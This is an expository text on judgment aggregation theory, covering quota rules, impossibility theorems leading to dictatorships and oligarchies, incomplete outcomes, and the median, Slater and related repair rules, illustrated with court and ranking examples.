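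In Dietrich and List's example from 2007, one minister accepts all three propositions, a second accepts only b, and a third accepts only the biconditional. Majorities reject a but accept b and the biconditional, which is inconsistent. The odd-number rule accepts a, which has one supporter, and rejects the other two, which have two each. The result is consistent, and the rule is also neutral, so it satisfies all five of List and Pettit's conditions on an agenda without conjunctions. But the rule violates monotonicity, and no government would want to conclude that a country has weapons of mass destruction because one minister out of three thinks so, then change its mind when a second minister agrees. Requiring monotonicity excludes very few rules that a group would want to use.

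### How strongly the surviving rules favour a default

An agenda that is not blocked may still leave a group with an unattractive rule. Suppose nine judges hear a case in which the defendant signed a contract and broke it. Each judge has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each question, and all errors are independent. Under the unanimity rule, the court finds the defendant liable only if all nine judges are right about both questions, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. Taking majority votes on p and q and deriving the verdict from them violates independence, but the court would then find the defendant liable in 99.8 per cent of such cases.

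The agenda determines the default here, even if the group would prefer a different one. Groups sometimes want a strong default. Many people think it should be hard to convict someone of a crime, for example, and a unanimity requirement lets any juror prevent a conviction. But if a defendant were liable for either of two wrongs, so that the agenda contained "p or q" instead of "p and q", the only quota rule with rational outcomes would accept each of p, q and "p or q" whenever at least one judge accepted it. A single judge could then hold the defendant liable against the views of all the others. Neither the seriousness of the case nor the consequences of errors explains why this change of doctrine should turn one judge's power to clear the defendant into a power to hold him liable.

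Dietrich and List's agenda of a, b and "if a then b" has the same structure. If a is the claim that a country has weapons of mass destruction and b is the proposal to take action against it, the only solution accepts a when every minister does, but accepts b when at least one does. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule", which understates the problem, since one minister could commit the government to action even if all the others opposed it.

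On other agendas, the bias is weaker or absent. In the damages case, any quotas work if they never decrease as the amount increases, so the court can use majority voting for every amount.

An example from Nehring and Puppe lies between these extremes. A group elects a committee from several candidates and must elect at least one. With five candidates, the only minimally inconsistent set, apart from pairs of a proposition and its negation, is the rejection of all five. If ten people vote and all candidates face the same quota, the allowance for rejecting each candidate is at most 1, because five allowances of 2 would add up to 10. Rejecting a candidate therefore takes at least nine votes, and two votes are enough to elect one. The group could elect all five. If it also limits the committee to three members, the agenda becomes blocked, and no anonymous quota rule works with more than one voter.

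Dietrich and List concluded in 2013 that for many real decision problems, deciding each proposition separately "is not democratically feasible". That seems right for agendas like the court's, where a conclusion depends on several premises. Groups that only choose a quantity or answer unrelated questions can still use majority voting. A court that finds the unanimity rule unacceptable and keeps independence must give up anonymity or leave some propositions undecided.

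## What dropping anonymity makes possible

A court that gives up anonymity can still decide each proposition by a vote on that proposition alone and always reach a single rational outcome. Nehring and Puppe call a resolute rule *Arrowian* if it is independent, preserves unanimity and always returns rational outcomes. Dictatorships are Arrowian on every agenda, so the question is which agendas also allow Arrowian rules that are not dictatorships.

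### Neutral rules

Suppose the group also wants neutrality and monotonicity, as majority voting provides. On many agendas, only a dictator can then satisfy it:

*If some minimally inconsistent set has three or more members, every resolute rule that is neutral, independent and monotonic and has rational outcomes is a dictatorship.*

*The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) sketches a proof that narrows the winning coalitions to one person. In the following version, r, s and t are three members of the minimally inconsistent set.

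1. *The same coalitions win for every proposition.* One can consistently reject any single member of the set and accept all the others. So a coalition can accept r and reject s while everyone else does the reverse. Then r and "not s" have the same supporters, so by neutrality and independence the same coalitions win for both. This argument pairs each of r, s and t with the negation of each of the others, which links all six propositions. Any further proposition can share its supporters with r or with "not r" in the same way.
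2. *Of any coalition and its complement, exactly one wins.* If a coalition accepts r and everyone else rejects it, the group accepts exactly one of r and "not r", and the same coalitions win for both. The whole group therefore wins and the empty coalition loses, since by monotonicity the empty coalition could win only if the whole group did too.
3. *If coalitions C and D win, so does their overlap.* Let the people in both C and D reject only r, let the rest of C reject only s, and let everyone outside C reject only t. The group accepts t, because exactly the members of C do. It accepts s by monotonicity, because everyone in D does. It also accepts any other members of the set, because everybody does. It must therefore reject r, and the people who reject r are exactly those in both C and D.
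4. *One person decides everything.* By step 3, the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves, so there is at least one such person, i. Everyone except i cannot form a winning coalition, so by step 2 i wins alone. By monotonicity, every coalition that includes i wins, and no other coalition does.

The three-judge example is a case of step 3. If judges 1 and 2 can get p accepted, and judges 1 and 3 can get q accepted, the court must accept "p and q" even though only judge 1 does. Judge 1 must therefore be able to win alone.

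If every minimally inconsistent set is a pair, an odd number of people can use majority voting, which is neutral and monotonic. So a group that insists on both properties gains no new agendas by giving up anonymity.

### Totally blocked agendas and Arrow's theorem

Without neutrality, different coalitions may win for different propositions, but logical connections within the agenda can prevent this. Under an Arrowian rule, if a chain of conditional entailments leads from s to t, every coalition that wins for s also wins for t. An agenda is *totally blocked* if such chains lead from every proposition to every other, in which case the same coalitions must win for all of them.

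A totally blocked agenda always has a minimally inconsistent set with three or more members. If all its minimally inconsistent sets were pairs, every conditional entailment would be an ordinary entailment, and a chain from s to "not s" would make s self-contradictory. The proof for neutral rules therefore applies to every monotonic Arrowian rule on a totally blocked agenda. Nehring and Puppe show that totally blocked agendas are also the only ones on which all such rules are dictatorships.

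Without assuming monotonicity, one needs a second condition. An agenda is *even-number-negatable* if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates some two of its propositions, r and s. On a totally blocked agenda, this condition makes the rule monotonic. Suppose coalition C wins and D is a larger coalition containing C. Let the members of C reject only s, the rest of D reject both r and s, and everyone outside D reject only r. The group accepts r, because exactly the members of C do, and it accepts the other propositions in the set unanimously. It must therefore reject s. Exactly the members of D reject s, so D wins too.

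Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, proved that for groups of three or more, all Arrowian rules are dictatorships if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and even-number-negatable. Dietrich and List independently proved that the two conditions are sufficient.

The second condition rarely fails, but it does fail for the government's agenda of a, b and "a if and only if b", which is totally blocked. Dokow and Holzman show that every Arrowian rule for this agenda selects a subgroup with an odd number of members and accepts whatever an odd number of them accept. If the subgroup has only one member, that member is a dictator. Dokow and Holzman also show that the condition fails only on agendas whose propositions can be expressed using just "not" and "if and only if".

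The best-known consequence is a theorem about rankings that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three alternatives x, y and z, one chain leads from "x is better than y" to its negation:

- "x is better than y" conditionally entails "x is better than z", given "y is better than z".
- "x is better than z" conditionally entails "y is better than z", given "y is better than x".
- "y is better than z" conditionally entails "y is better than x", given "z is better than x".

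Similar chains connect all the other propositions, so the ranking agenda is totally blocked. It is also even-number-negatable, because reversing two of the three comparisons in a cycle produces a ranking. So with three or more alternatives, a rule that decides each comparison separately, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a ranking must copy one person's ranking. Arrow's own version also allows indifference between alternatives, a case Dokow and Holzman treat in a later paper.

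Small changes can make an agenda totally blocked. The judges might also have to vote on "p or q", perhaps because the defendant pays his own legal costs if the plaintiff proves either point. Dictatorships are then the only rules left to the court, by Dokow and Holzman's theorem. The same happens when a group that must elect at least one of five candidates to a committee also limits the committee to three members.

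### The court's oligarchies

The court's original agenda is not totally blocked, because no chain leads from the negations back to p, q or "p and q". Chains do run in both directions among these three propositions, so under an Arrowian rule the same coalitions win for all of them. Two further facts determine the rule:

- If C and D win, so does their overlap. Let exactly the members of C accept p and exactly the members of D accept q. The court accepts both and must accept "p and q", whose supporters are the people in both coalitions.
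- If C wins, so does any larger coalition D that contains it. Let the members of C accept everything, let the rest of D accept only p, and let everyone else reject everything. The court accepts "p and q", so it must accept p, whose supporters are the members of D.

The winning coalitions are therefore all those that contain a certain nonempty group M. The rule is an oligarchy in which the members of M are the oligarchs and the default is to reject everything. With three judges, the seven possible rules are three dictatorships, three oligarchies of two judges, and the unanimity rule.

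A smaller oligarchy reduces the bias in favour of the defendant, but it uses the opinions of fewer judges. Suppose again that each of nine judges answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The table compares oligarchies with the non-independent rule that takes majority votes on p and q and derives the verdict from the results.

| Who decides | Liable defendant found liable | Defendant who broke no contract found liable |
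|---|---|---|
| One judge | 81% | 9% |
| Two oligarchs | 66% | 0.8% |
| Three oligarchs | 53% | 0.07% |
| Nine oligarchs | 15% | almost never |
| Majority votes on p and q | 99.8% | 0.09% |

The second column covers cases with a contract but no breach. The court needs three oligarchs to avoid false findings of liability about as well as the majority rule does, but they would clear nearly half of all liable defendants.

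Dietrich and List proved the general theorem in 2013: *for groups of three or more, all Arrowian rules are oligarchies if and only if the agenda is semi-blocked and even-number-negatable.* An agenda is *semi-blocked* if, for any two propositions s and t, chains run in both directions between s and t or between s and "not t". The court's agenda meets both conditions without being totally blocked, so all its Arrowian rules are oligarchies but not all are dictatorships.

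Oligarchies can also overrule a view that everybody shares. Each judge in the three-judge example accepts at least one of p and q, but if judges 2 and 3 were the oligarchs, the group would reject both. Dietrich and List show that if some minimally inconsistent set has three or more members, every Arrowian rule except a dictatorship sometimes leads the group to reject two propositions even though every individual accepts at least one of them.

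### Individual vetoes

Every oligarch has a veto, and vetoes are harder to avoid than dictators. An agenda is *minimally blocked* if chains run in both directions between two propositions that are not logically equivalent, as they do between p and q. Dietrich and List prove that on such an agenda, every independent rule with rational outcomes gives at least one individual a veto, however large the group is.

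On other agendas, suitable rules exist for large enough groups, but never for a group with no more members than the largest minimally inconsistent set. Suppose five people must elect at least one of five candidates, and each votes for a different candidate and against the other four. Each candidate is then rejected by four people. If no individual has a veto, the group must reject all five candidates, which violates the requirement to elect at least one. With a sixth voter, the group can elect every candidate who gets at least two votes. Six votes among five candidates give at least one candidate two votes, and no single voter can secure or block a candidate against the other five voters.

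This last rule is anonymous, and Dietrich and List's theorem stays the same if one also requires anonymity. A group that wants to avoid vetoes therefore cannot extend the range of possible agendas by treating its members unequally.

### Treating a proposition and its negation alike

The court's oligarchies with two or more members favour "not p" over p. Dietrich and List (2005) call a rule *unbiased* if it treats each proposition and its negation alike. If exactly the same people accept p in one profile as accept "not p" in another, the group must accept p in the first if and only if it accepts "not p" in the second. This is weaker than full neutrality, because a group could still decide p by majority and leave q to an expert. If outcomes are rational, unbiasedness implies independence, because any two profiles in which p has the same supporters can be compared with a third in which those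 people accept "not p".

The result is almost as restrictive as the one for neutral rules. *Suppose an agenda is even-number-negatable, has a minimally inconsistent set with three or more members, and cannot be divided into logically unconnected parts. Then every unbiased, unanimity-preserving rule with rational outcomes is a dictatorship.*

If a rule is unbiased and s conditionally entails t, the same coalitions win for both. Every coalition that wins for s wins for t because of the entailment. "Not t" also conditionally entails "not s", so every coalition that wins for "not t" wins for "not s". Unbiasedness means that the same coalitions win for a proposition as for its negation, so every coalition that wins for t also wins for s. If the agenda has no unconnected parts, these entailments link all its propositions, so the same coalitions win for every proposition.

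Without unanimity preservation, a group could also adopt one person's judgments on some propositions and reverse them on others. For example, it could always adopt the reverse of somebody's ranking. On the court's agenda, every such reversal sometimes gives an irrational outcome, so dictatorships are the only unbiased rules.

This need not be a serious loss for a court, because p and "not p" have different roles in a case. The theorem is more troubling for rankings, where "x is better than y" and its negation differ only in the names of the alternatives.

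### Comparing four agendas

The table applies the conditions to four examples: the court's agenda, rankings of three or more alternatives, the town council's choice of a bridge, and the election of at least one of five candidates. The exclusions apply to groups of three or more members.

| Agenda condition | Arrowian rules it excludes | Court | Rankings | Bridge | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
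| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | All except dictatorships | no | yes | no | no |
| Semi-blocked and even-number-negatable | All except oligarchies | yes | yes | no | no |
| Blocked | Anonymous rules for even-sized groups | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimally blocked | Rules without individual vetoes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No unconnected parts, a minimally inconsistent set of three or more, and even-number-negatable | Unbiased rules except dictatorships | yes | yes | yes | yes |

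### Choice functions and modal propositions

Arrow's theorem applies when a group must produce a ranking, so asking the group only for choices might avoid the theorem's conclusion. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe 2025) studies this possibility. A choice function specifies which options are acceptable from each menu, and the agenda consists of propositions such as "x is acceptable from the menu {x, y, z}". Which monotonic Arrowian rules are possible depends on the consistency conditions that choices from different menus must satisfy.

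Two common requirements are *contraction* and *expansion*. Under contraction, an option that is acceptable from a menu stays acceptable when other options are removed. Under expansion, an option that is acceptable from each of two menus is also acceptable from the combined menu. If choices must satisfy both, only dictatorships remain. With four or more options, expansion alone makes one person a dictator on every menu except the full one. On the full menu, the group must accept whatever that person accepts, but it may accept other options too.

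Oligarchies become possible if one keeps contraction but replaces expansion with a different condition. This condition requires that if a smaller menu contains every option acceptable from a larger one, everything acceptable from the smaller menu is also acceptable from the larger. The group then accepts any option that at least one oligarch accepts. Suppose one oligarch ranks x above y above z and the other ranks z above y above x. The group accepts y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but accepts only x and z from {x, y, z}, which violates expansion.

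If the group only has to accept at least one option from every menu, it can use quotas and treat everyone alike. When n people each accept at least one of m options, some option has at least n/m supporters, so any quota up to n/m, rounded up, works. This quota is very low for large menus. Kretz and Puppe acknowledge that their independence condition is stronger than Arrow's, which lets the group's choice from a menu depend on how people rank all the options in it.

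Another extension concerns statements about what must be true. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* considers agendas built from one proposition p by repeatedly applying operators such as "necessarily". In the usual semantics, p is necessarily true at a possible world if p is true at every world accessible from it. The paper arranges the worlds in a ring, so that each proposition on the agenda means that p is true throughout a certain stretch of the ring.

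For example, each proposition might state that it rains on three consecutive days of the week. If it rains from Monday to Wednesday and from Wednesday to Friday, it must also rain from Tuesday to Thursday. The overlap between these claims produces minimally inconsistent sets of three propositions, even though the agenda contains no "and" or "or".

The paper proves that every unbiased, unanimity-preserving rule on such an agenda is a dictatorship. The theorem depends on unbiasedness, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as a failure of proposition-by-proposition aggregation. Without that condition, the group can use a rule that accepts a claim of rain only when every member does. If the group rejects a claim, some member also rejects it while accepting every claim the group accepts, so the outcome is consistent. Chains connect all the claims with one another, but none leads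 from a negation back to a claim. As with the court's agenda, the Arrowian rules are therefore oligarchies, and one of them treats everyone alike.

### Where unequal treatment helps

Unequal treatment is most useful on agendas where majority voting works for odd-sized groups. In the damages case, four judges can tie. Giving the senior judge a second vote prevents ties and keeps the outcome rational, because any two weighted majorities share at least one judge, as ordinary majorities do.

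Dropping anonymity can also help when an agenda has unconnected parts. For example, a council that must rank three road schemes and, separately, three job applicants could let its engineer decide the first ranking and its personnel officer the second, but each part would still have its own dictator.

Nehring and Puppe prove that if an agenda allows no anonymous, monotonic Arrowian rule for any group size, then every monotonic Arrowian rule on that agenda has a local dictator.

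The town council's bridge is an example. The propositions other than the one about a toll bridge form a totally blocked and even-number-negatable agenda, so one councillor must decide whether to build a bridge and what to build it from. Any coalition that wins for a toll bridge must also win for a bridge, so it must include that councillor. The other councillors can influence only the toll, which they can block but not impose.

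## Anonymous rules that leave some propositions undecided

A group can keep both anonymity and independence by giving up completeness. For example, it can set a *uniform quota* m and accept any proposition, negated or not, that at least m of its n members accept. If neither p nor "not p" reaches the quota, the group leaves p undecided. The rule is resolute, anonymous, neutral, independent and monotonic. If the quota is high enough, the outcome is also always consistent.

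### How high the quota must be

Let k be the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimally inconsistent set. Dietrich and List give the exact condition in their 2007 paper on quota rules:

*A uniform quota m guarantees consistent outcomes if and only if m > n(k − 1)/k.*

The quota must therefore exceed half the group if k is 2, two thirds if k is 3, and three quarters if k is 4.

The proof reuses the argument about allowances, which does not depend on completeness. That argument shows that a quota rule is consistent if and only if the allowances in every minimally inconsistent set add up to less than n. Under a uniform quota m, every proposition has the allowance n − m, so the largest total is k(n − m). This is less than n exactly when m > n(k − 1)/k.

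On the court's agenda, k is 3. With 30 judges, the quota must be more than 20. A quota of 20 fails if the three-judge example occurs ten times over:

| | p | q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judges | accept | accept | reject |
| 10 judges | accept | reject | accept |
| 10 judges | reject | accept | accept |
| Votes in favour | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The court accepts all three propositions, which cannot be true together. With a quota of 21, it accepts none of them. No other profile can make the court accept all three at that quota, because each proposition would have at most nine opponents, giving at most 27 rejections in total, while each of the 30 judges must reject at least one proposition.

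In a court of three, the quota must be more than two votes, so only unanimity works. A court of four can use ordinary majority voting, since a majority is three votes, which is more than two thirds of the court.

For rankings, the largest minimally inconsistent set is a cycle through all the alternatives, so k is the number of alternatives. To rule out cycles, thirty people ranking five alternatives need a quota of at least 25, and with ten alternatives they need at least 28. If there are at least as many alternatives as people, the quota must be unanimity. Dietrich and List note that Craven in 1971 and Ferejohn and Grether in 1974 had found this bound for preferences.

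### What the group leaves open

With 30 judges and a quota of 21, the court leaves a proposition undecided whenever it has between 10 and 20 supporters. Any ten judges can therefore prevent a decision on any question. A higher quota would leave more propositions undecided, so the group has reason to choose the lowest quota that ensures consistency. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) confirms that majority voting leaves the fewest propositions undecided among quota rules with the same threshold for every proposition and its negation. However, that threshold is usually too low for consistency on the court's agenda.

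A second drawback is that the group may accept some propositions without accepting what follows from them. Suppose 20 of the 30 judges accept both p and q, nine accept only q, and one accepts only p. Then p has 21 supporters and q has 29, but "p and q" has only 20. The court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but makes no finding on whether he is liable.

This outcome is not deductively closed, because it omits a proposition that it entails. Dietrich and List show that if k is at least 3, unanimity is the only uniform quota that guarantees closed outcomes. The proof generalizes the example. Suppose r, s and t belong to a minimally inconsistent set, and the quota m is less than n. Suppose also that n − m people reject only r, one person rejects only s, and the other m − 1 reject only t. The group accepts every proposition in the set other than t, and together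 these entail "not t". But only m − 1 people accept "not t", one fewer than the quota requires.

The group could add the missing consequences after the vote. This never creates an inconsistency, because everything that follows from a consistent set is consistent with it. But it violates independence. In the example, the court would add "p and q", which 20 judges accept. If the other ten judges rejected everything, the same 20 would still accept "p and q", but neither p nor q would reach the quota, so the court could not derive "p and q".

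### If the group must accept all the consequences

Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, was the first to study independent rules whose outcomes are deductively closed but may be incomplete. He calls completeness "a strong and unnatural assumption" and blames it for the earlier impossibility theorems. But he found that the possible rules are still oligarchic without it, meaning that there is a smallest group of individuals, the oligarchs, whose unanimous acceptance of a proposition is enough for the collective to accept it.

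Call a coalition decisive if the group accepts everything that all its members accept. The main step of the proof is that if coalitions A and B are decisive, so is their overlap:

1. Suppose everyone in both A and B accepts x, and choose a proposition y that is logically independent of x.
2. Without changing anybody's judgment on x, let the members of A who are not in B accept y, and let the members of B who are not in A accept "not y".
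3. Everyone in A now accepts "x or y", and everyone in B accepts "x or not y". The group therefore accepts both, and since they entail x, it must accept x.
4. By independence, the group also accepted x before the judgments on y changed.

In a finite group, the members common to all decisive coalitions therefore form a decisive coalition themselves, and they are the oligarchs. The proofs of the dictatorship theorems narrow the decisive coalitions in the same way, then use completeness to reduce the oligarchs to one. List points out that only this last step fails when the group may leave questions open.

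Gärdenfors needs an infinite agenda, in which every proposition that could be true follows from a logically stronger one. His oligarchs' agreement is also only sufficient, so the group might accept other propositions too. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, remove both limitations. On suitable agendas, they prove, the group accepts exactly those propositions that all the oligarchs accept:

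F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {all agenda propositions that every member of M accepts},

where M is a fixed nonempty set of individuals. These oligarchies have no default, so the group leaves open whatever the oligarchs disagree about. The theorem assumes that the rule is independent, preserves unanimity and always returns deductively closed outcomes. The agendas on which all such rules are oligarchies depend on what else the group requires:

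| Further requirement | Agendas that allow only oligarchies |
|---|---|
| None | Totally blocked and even-number-negatable |
| Monotonicity | Totally blocked |
| Neutrality | Even-number-negatable, with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more |
| Neutrality and monotonicity | With a minimally inconsistent set of three or more |

For groups of three or more, other rules exist whenever the agenda fails the condition. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, independently found that the conditions that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy when abstentions are allowed. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) derives the condition in the table's first row for groups whose members report probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments.

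An oligarchy is anonymous only if every member of the group is an oligarch. Anonymity therefore leaves a single rule, under which the group accepts a proposition only if all its members do. For rankings, the group puts x above y only if everyone does, and in Condorcet's puzzle it ranks nothing.

A much weaker condition than anonymity also has this effect. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Égré and Dietrich, 2026) requires only that each individual's judgments make a difference in at least one profile. An oligarchy ignores everyone outside M, so again everybody must be an oligarch. In this paper, the "individuals" are different ways of making a vague word precise, and the unanimity rule corresponds to the philosophical view that a vague sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. The theorem assumes an agenda that contains the conjunction of any two of its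 propositions. On such an agenda, giving some people more weight than others still leads to the unanimity rule unless the group ignores somebody completely.

Letting individuals abstain does not help either. Dietrich and List extend their theorem to individuals whose judgments are incomplete but consistent and deductively closed. The extended theorem holds even if the group's judgment on p can depend on who accepts "not p" as well as on who accepts p.

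The court's agenda is even-number-negatable and has a minimally inconsistent set of three, but it is not totally blocked. The theorem therefore applies only if the court requires neutrality. Without neutrality, the court could require unanimity to accept each of p, q and "p and q", but only a majority to accept each of their negations. This rule is anonymous and independent, and its outcomes are always consistent and closed. In the three-judge example, the court accepts only "not (p and q)". It clears the defendant by two votes to one without deciding whether there was no contract or no breach.

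The table compares three rules for the earlier court of nine judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time. The second defendant had a contract but did not break it.

| Votes needed | Liable defendant found liable | No verdict on him | Second defendant cleared | No verdict on him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for any proposition | 76% | 24% | 96% | 4% |
| 9 for any proposition | 15% | 85% | 43% | 57% |
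| 9 to accept p, q or "p and q", 5 to reject | 15% | 83% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The first rule is the only one of the three that can violate closure, and it reaches far more verdicts against liable defendants than the other two. A court that insists on both closure and independence never has to explain why it has not drawn an obvious conclusion, but it reaches far fewer of these verdicts.

### An incomplete outcome is not a tie

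A tie gives the group several complete answers to choose from, while a quota rule may give it a single answer that leaves some propositions undecided. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* similarly distinguishes a single classification that puts an object in several categories from a set of classifications that each put it in one.

A group could turn a tie into an incomplete outcome by keeping only the judgments that all the tied outcomes share. In the three-judge example, the median rule's three outcomes share no judgments. "Accept only q" rejects p, "accept only p" rejects q, and "accept everything" includes "p and q", which the other two reject. The court would get the empty judgment set, which is compatible with all four rational judgment sets, including "reject everything". The court would therefore lose information, because the median rule had excluded "reject everything".

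Other ties lose information in the same way. Of the 15 possible combinations of tied outcomes on the court's agenda, five have nothing in common, and all 15 together produce only ten different common parts. The agenda has too few propositions to distinguish them. If it also contained "p or q", the median rule would still return three outcomes, all accepting "p or q". Their common part would then include "p or q", which rules out "reject everything".

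Even so, keeping the common part is a useful rule. It is resolute and anonymous, and its outcomes are consistent and closed, because any proposition that follows from the common part belongs to every tied outcome. With three judges, it settles every question in 58 of the 64 profiles, whereas the unanimity rule does so only in the four where all the judges agree completely. The oligarchy theorems don't apply to it because it violates independence.

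### When a group can suspend judgment

Gärdenfors argues that if everyone is indifferent between p and "not p", or has no opinion, the group has no reason to choose either. The argument is most convincing for groups that report what they believe. A scientific panel that is evenly divided on a question would mislead its readers by announcing an answer. If it leaves the question undecided, readers can see where more evidence would help.

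List, however, points out that somebody often has to settle the questions on an agenda. He thinks supermajority rules may suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but warns that they risk stalemate and let small minorities veto judgments. When the question is whether to act, leaving it open usually means not acting, which is what the opponents wanted. A rule that formally treats a proposal and its negation alike can therefore still favour the status quo.

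A court may have to treat an undecided claim as failed, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. With a supermajority quota, this can bring back the original contradiction. If 21 judges accept p, 29 accept q and 20 accept "p and q", the court would declare that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. Under the unanimity rule, the same policy does not bring back the contradiction, because it only adds "reject everything" as the default.

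If only the verdict is urgent, the court can set different quotas so that only the other questions may be left undecided. Nine judges could decide "p and q" by majority, but require seven votes to accept p or q and five to reject either. By Dietrich and List's conditions for quota rules, the outcome is always consistent, and there is always a verdict. But if five judges accept everything and four reject everything, the court finds the defendant liable without deciding whether he had a contract. That may be acceptable for a panel that needs only a result, but a court has to give the defendant its reasons.

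## Anonymous rules that weigh all propositions together

A court that has to give reasons needs a complete and consistent outcome. If it also wants to treat its judges alike, the only independent rule it can use is the unanimity rule, so it must give up independence to use a better rule.

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, doubt that a group should want independence. Their example has six people and six propositions, which we can read as concerning five projects. Each person judges whether each project should go ahead and whether at least one must be dropped. In the first profile, everybody agrees that at least one must be dropped. Four people support project a and five support each of the others, so a is the natural one to drop. In the second profile, the same four people want all five projects and deny that any must be dropped, while the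 other two take the opposite view on every question. The majority outcome is then consistent and includes a. An independent rule cannot drop a in the first profile and keep it in the second, because a has the same supporters in both.

If independence is not required, a group can compare whole judgment sets. Considering only rational sets guarantees a rational outcome, and comparing them using only the number of people who hold each view makes the rule anonymous. The median rule, which minimizes total disagreements with the individual judgments, and several other rules work this way.

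### Repairing the majority outcome

Let M be the majority outcome. Lang and colleagues define the following rules, among others:

- The *maximal rule* finds every consistent part of M that would become inconsistent if one added any other member of M. It returns all rational judgment sets that contain such a part.
- The *Slater rule* does the same, but uses only the consistent parts with the most propositions. In an odd group, it therefore returns the rational judgment sets that reverse the fewest majority decisions.
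- The *ranked agenda rule* goes through the propositions from the most supporters to the fewest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. If several propositions have equally many supporters, the rule tries every order and returns all the results.
- The *Young rule* removes as few individuals as possible to make the majority outcome of the rest consistent. It returns all rational judgment sets that contain this outcome. If there are several smallest removals, it uses all of them.
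- The *minimal change rule* keeps everybody but changes as few individual judgments as possible, leaving each person's judgment set rational, until the majority outcome is consistent.

In the three-judge example, M is {p, q, not (p and q)}. Any two of these propositions are consistent and settle the third question, so the maximal and Slater rules both return the three judges' own judgment sets. The ranked agenda rule gives the same result, because all three propositions have two votes and the court accepts whichever two it considers first.

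The Young rule returns all four rational judgment sets. It has to remove one judge, and a majority of the remaining two requires both to agree. Without judge 1, the others agree only on "not (p and q)", which is compatible with accepting only p, accepting only q, or rejecting everything. Without judge 2, they agree only on q, and without judge 3, only on p. Each of these judgments is compatible with accepting everything. The rule is just as uninformative in Condorcet's puzzle, where it returns all six rankings.

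The minimal change rule returns two outcomes, and both clear the defendant. If judge 2 rejected p, the majority would accept only q, and if judge 3 rejected q, it would accept only p. Each outcome requires changing one judgment. A majority for "p and q" would require changing two, since a judge who accepts only p would have to change their judgments on both q and the conjunction.

The rules also differ on a seven-judge profile from Everaere and colleagues. Three judges accept everything, two accept only p, and two accept only q, so p and q each get five votes and "not (p and q)" gets four.

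| Rule | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median | everything, only p, or only q | everything |
| Slater | everything, only p, or only q | everything, only p, or only q |
| Maximal | everything, only p, or only q | everything, only p, or only q |
| Ranked agenda | everything, only p, or only q | everything |
| Young | all four | everything |
| Minimal change | only p or only q | everything, only p, or only q |

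The Slater and maximal rules still produce a three-way tie because they ignore the sizes of the majorities. Everaere and colleagues consider the weaker support for "not (p and q)" enough reason to reject it.

### When an odd group gets a tie

If the group is odd and M is consistent, each of these six rules returns only M. The maximal and Slater rules keep all of M. The ranked agenda rule considers every majority proposition before any minority proposition, and accepts all the majority propositions. The Young rule removes nothing, and the minimal change rule changes nothing. The median rule selects M because any other judgment set reverses at least one majority and so adds disagreements. An odd group can therefore get a tie under these rules only if its majority outcome is inconsistent.

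These rules can return a single outcome even when the majority outcome is inconsistent, as the second column shows. But in Condorcet's puzzle they must return a tie. They use only the votes and the logical relations between the propositions, so they satisfy both anonymity and renaming neutrality, and no resolute rule with rational outcomes can satisfy both in that case.

Some rules that compare whole judgment sets can produce ties even when the majority outcome M is consistent. One of them minimizes the largest number of disagreements with any individual. If two judges reject everything and the third accepts only p, then rejecting everything and accepting only p each have at most one disagreement with any judge. The rule returns both, although rejecting everything is the majority outcome and two of the three judges hold it. This could suit a group that wants to keep its most dissatisfied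 member as content as possible, but a court has little reason to give one dissenter that much influence.

### Twenty-one judges

The median and Slater rules can also disagree when neither produces a tie. In an example from Endriss, 21 judges consider a claim that can succeed in three ways: if p is true, if q₁ and q₂ are both true, or if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all true. The agenda contains these six propositions and two equivalent statements that the claim succeeds. One judge accepts only p among the six, ten accept only q₁ and q₂, and ten accept only r₁, r₂ and r₃. All 21 accept both statements that the claim succeeds.

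Majorities accept the verdict but reject all six grounds for it. The court can remove the contradiction in four ways:

| Repair | Majority decisions reversed | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Accept p | one, with 20 votes | 70 |
| Accept q₁ and q₂ | two, with 11 votes each | 53 |
| Accept r₁, r₂ and r₃ | three, with 11 votes each | 54 |
| Reject both statements of the verdict | two, with 21 votes each | 93 |

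The Slater rule chooses the first repair because that repair reverses only one decision, although 20 of the 21 judges reject p. The median rule chooses the second. The ranked agenda rule first accepts the verdict and "not p", then returns the second and third repairs as a tie. The maximal rule returns all four. The Young rule returns 11 outcomes, because removing the judge who accepts p leaves ten votes on each side of every q and r.

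Endriss has to include the verdict twice for the Slater rule to return a single outcome. If the agenda contained the verdict only once, rejecting it would reverse one majority decision, the same number as accepting p, so the Slater rule would return a tie between accepting p and dismissing a claim that every judge upholds. The median rule also depends on wording. If the agenda contained three equivalent versions of q₁, the second repair would reverse four narrow majorities instead of two, and the median rule would switch to the third repair. A group that uses either rule therefore needs to check its agenda for duplicates.

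### Reinforcement, monotonicity and unanimity

Lang and colleagues determine which of the set-valued axioms each rule satisfies:

| Rule | Reinforcement | Monotonicity | Weak unanimity | Strong unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | yes | yes | no | no |
| Slater | no | yes | no | no |
| Maximal | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked agenda | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Young | no | yes | yes | yes |
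| Minimal change | no | no | no | no |

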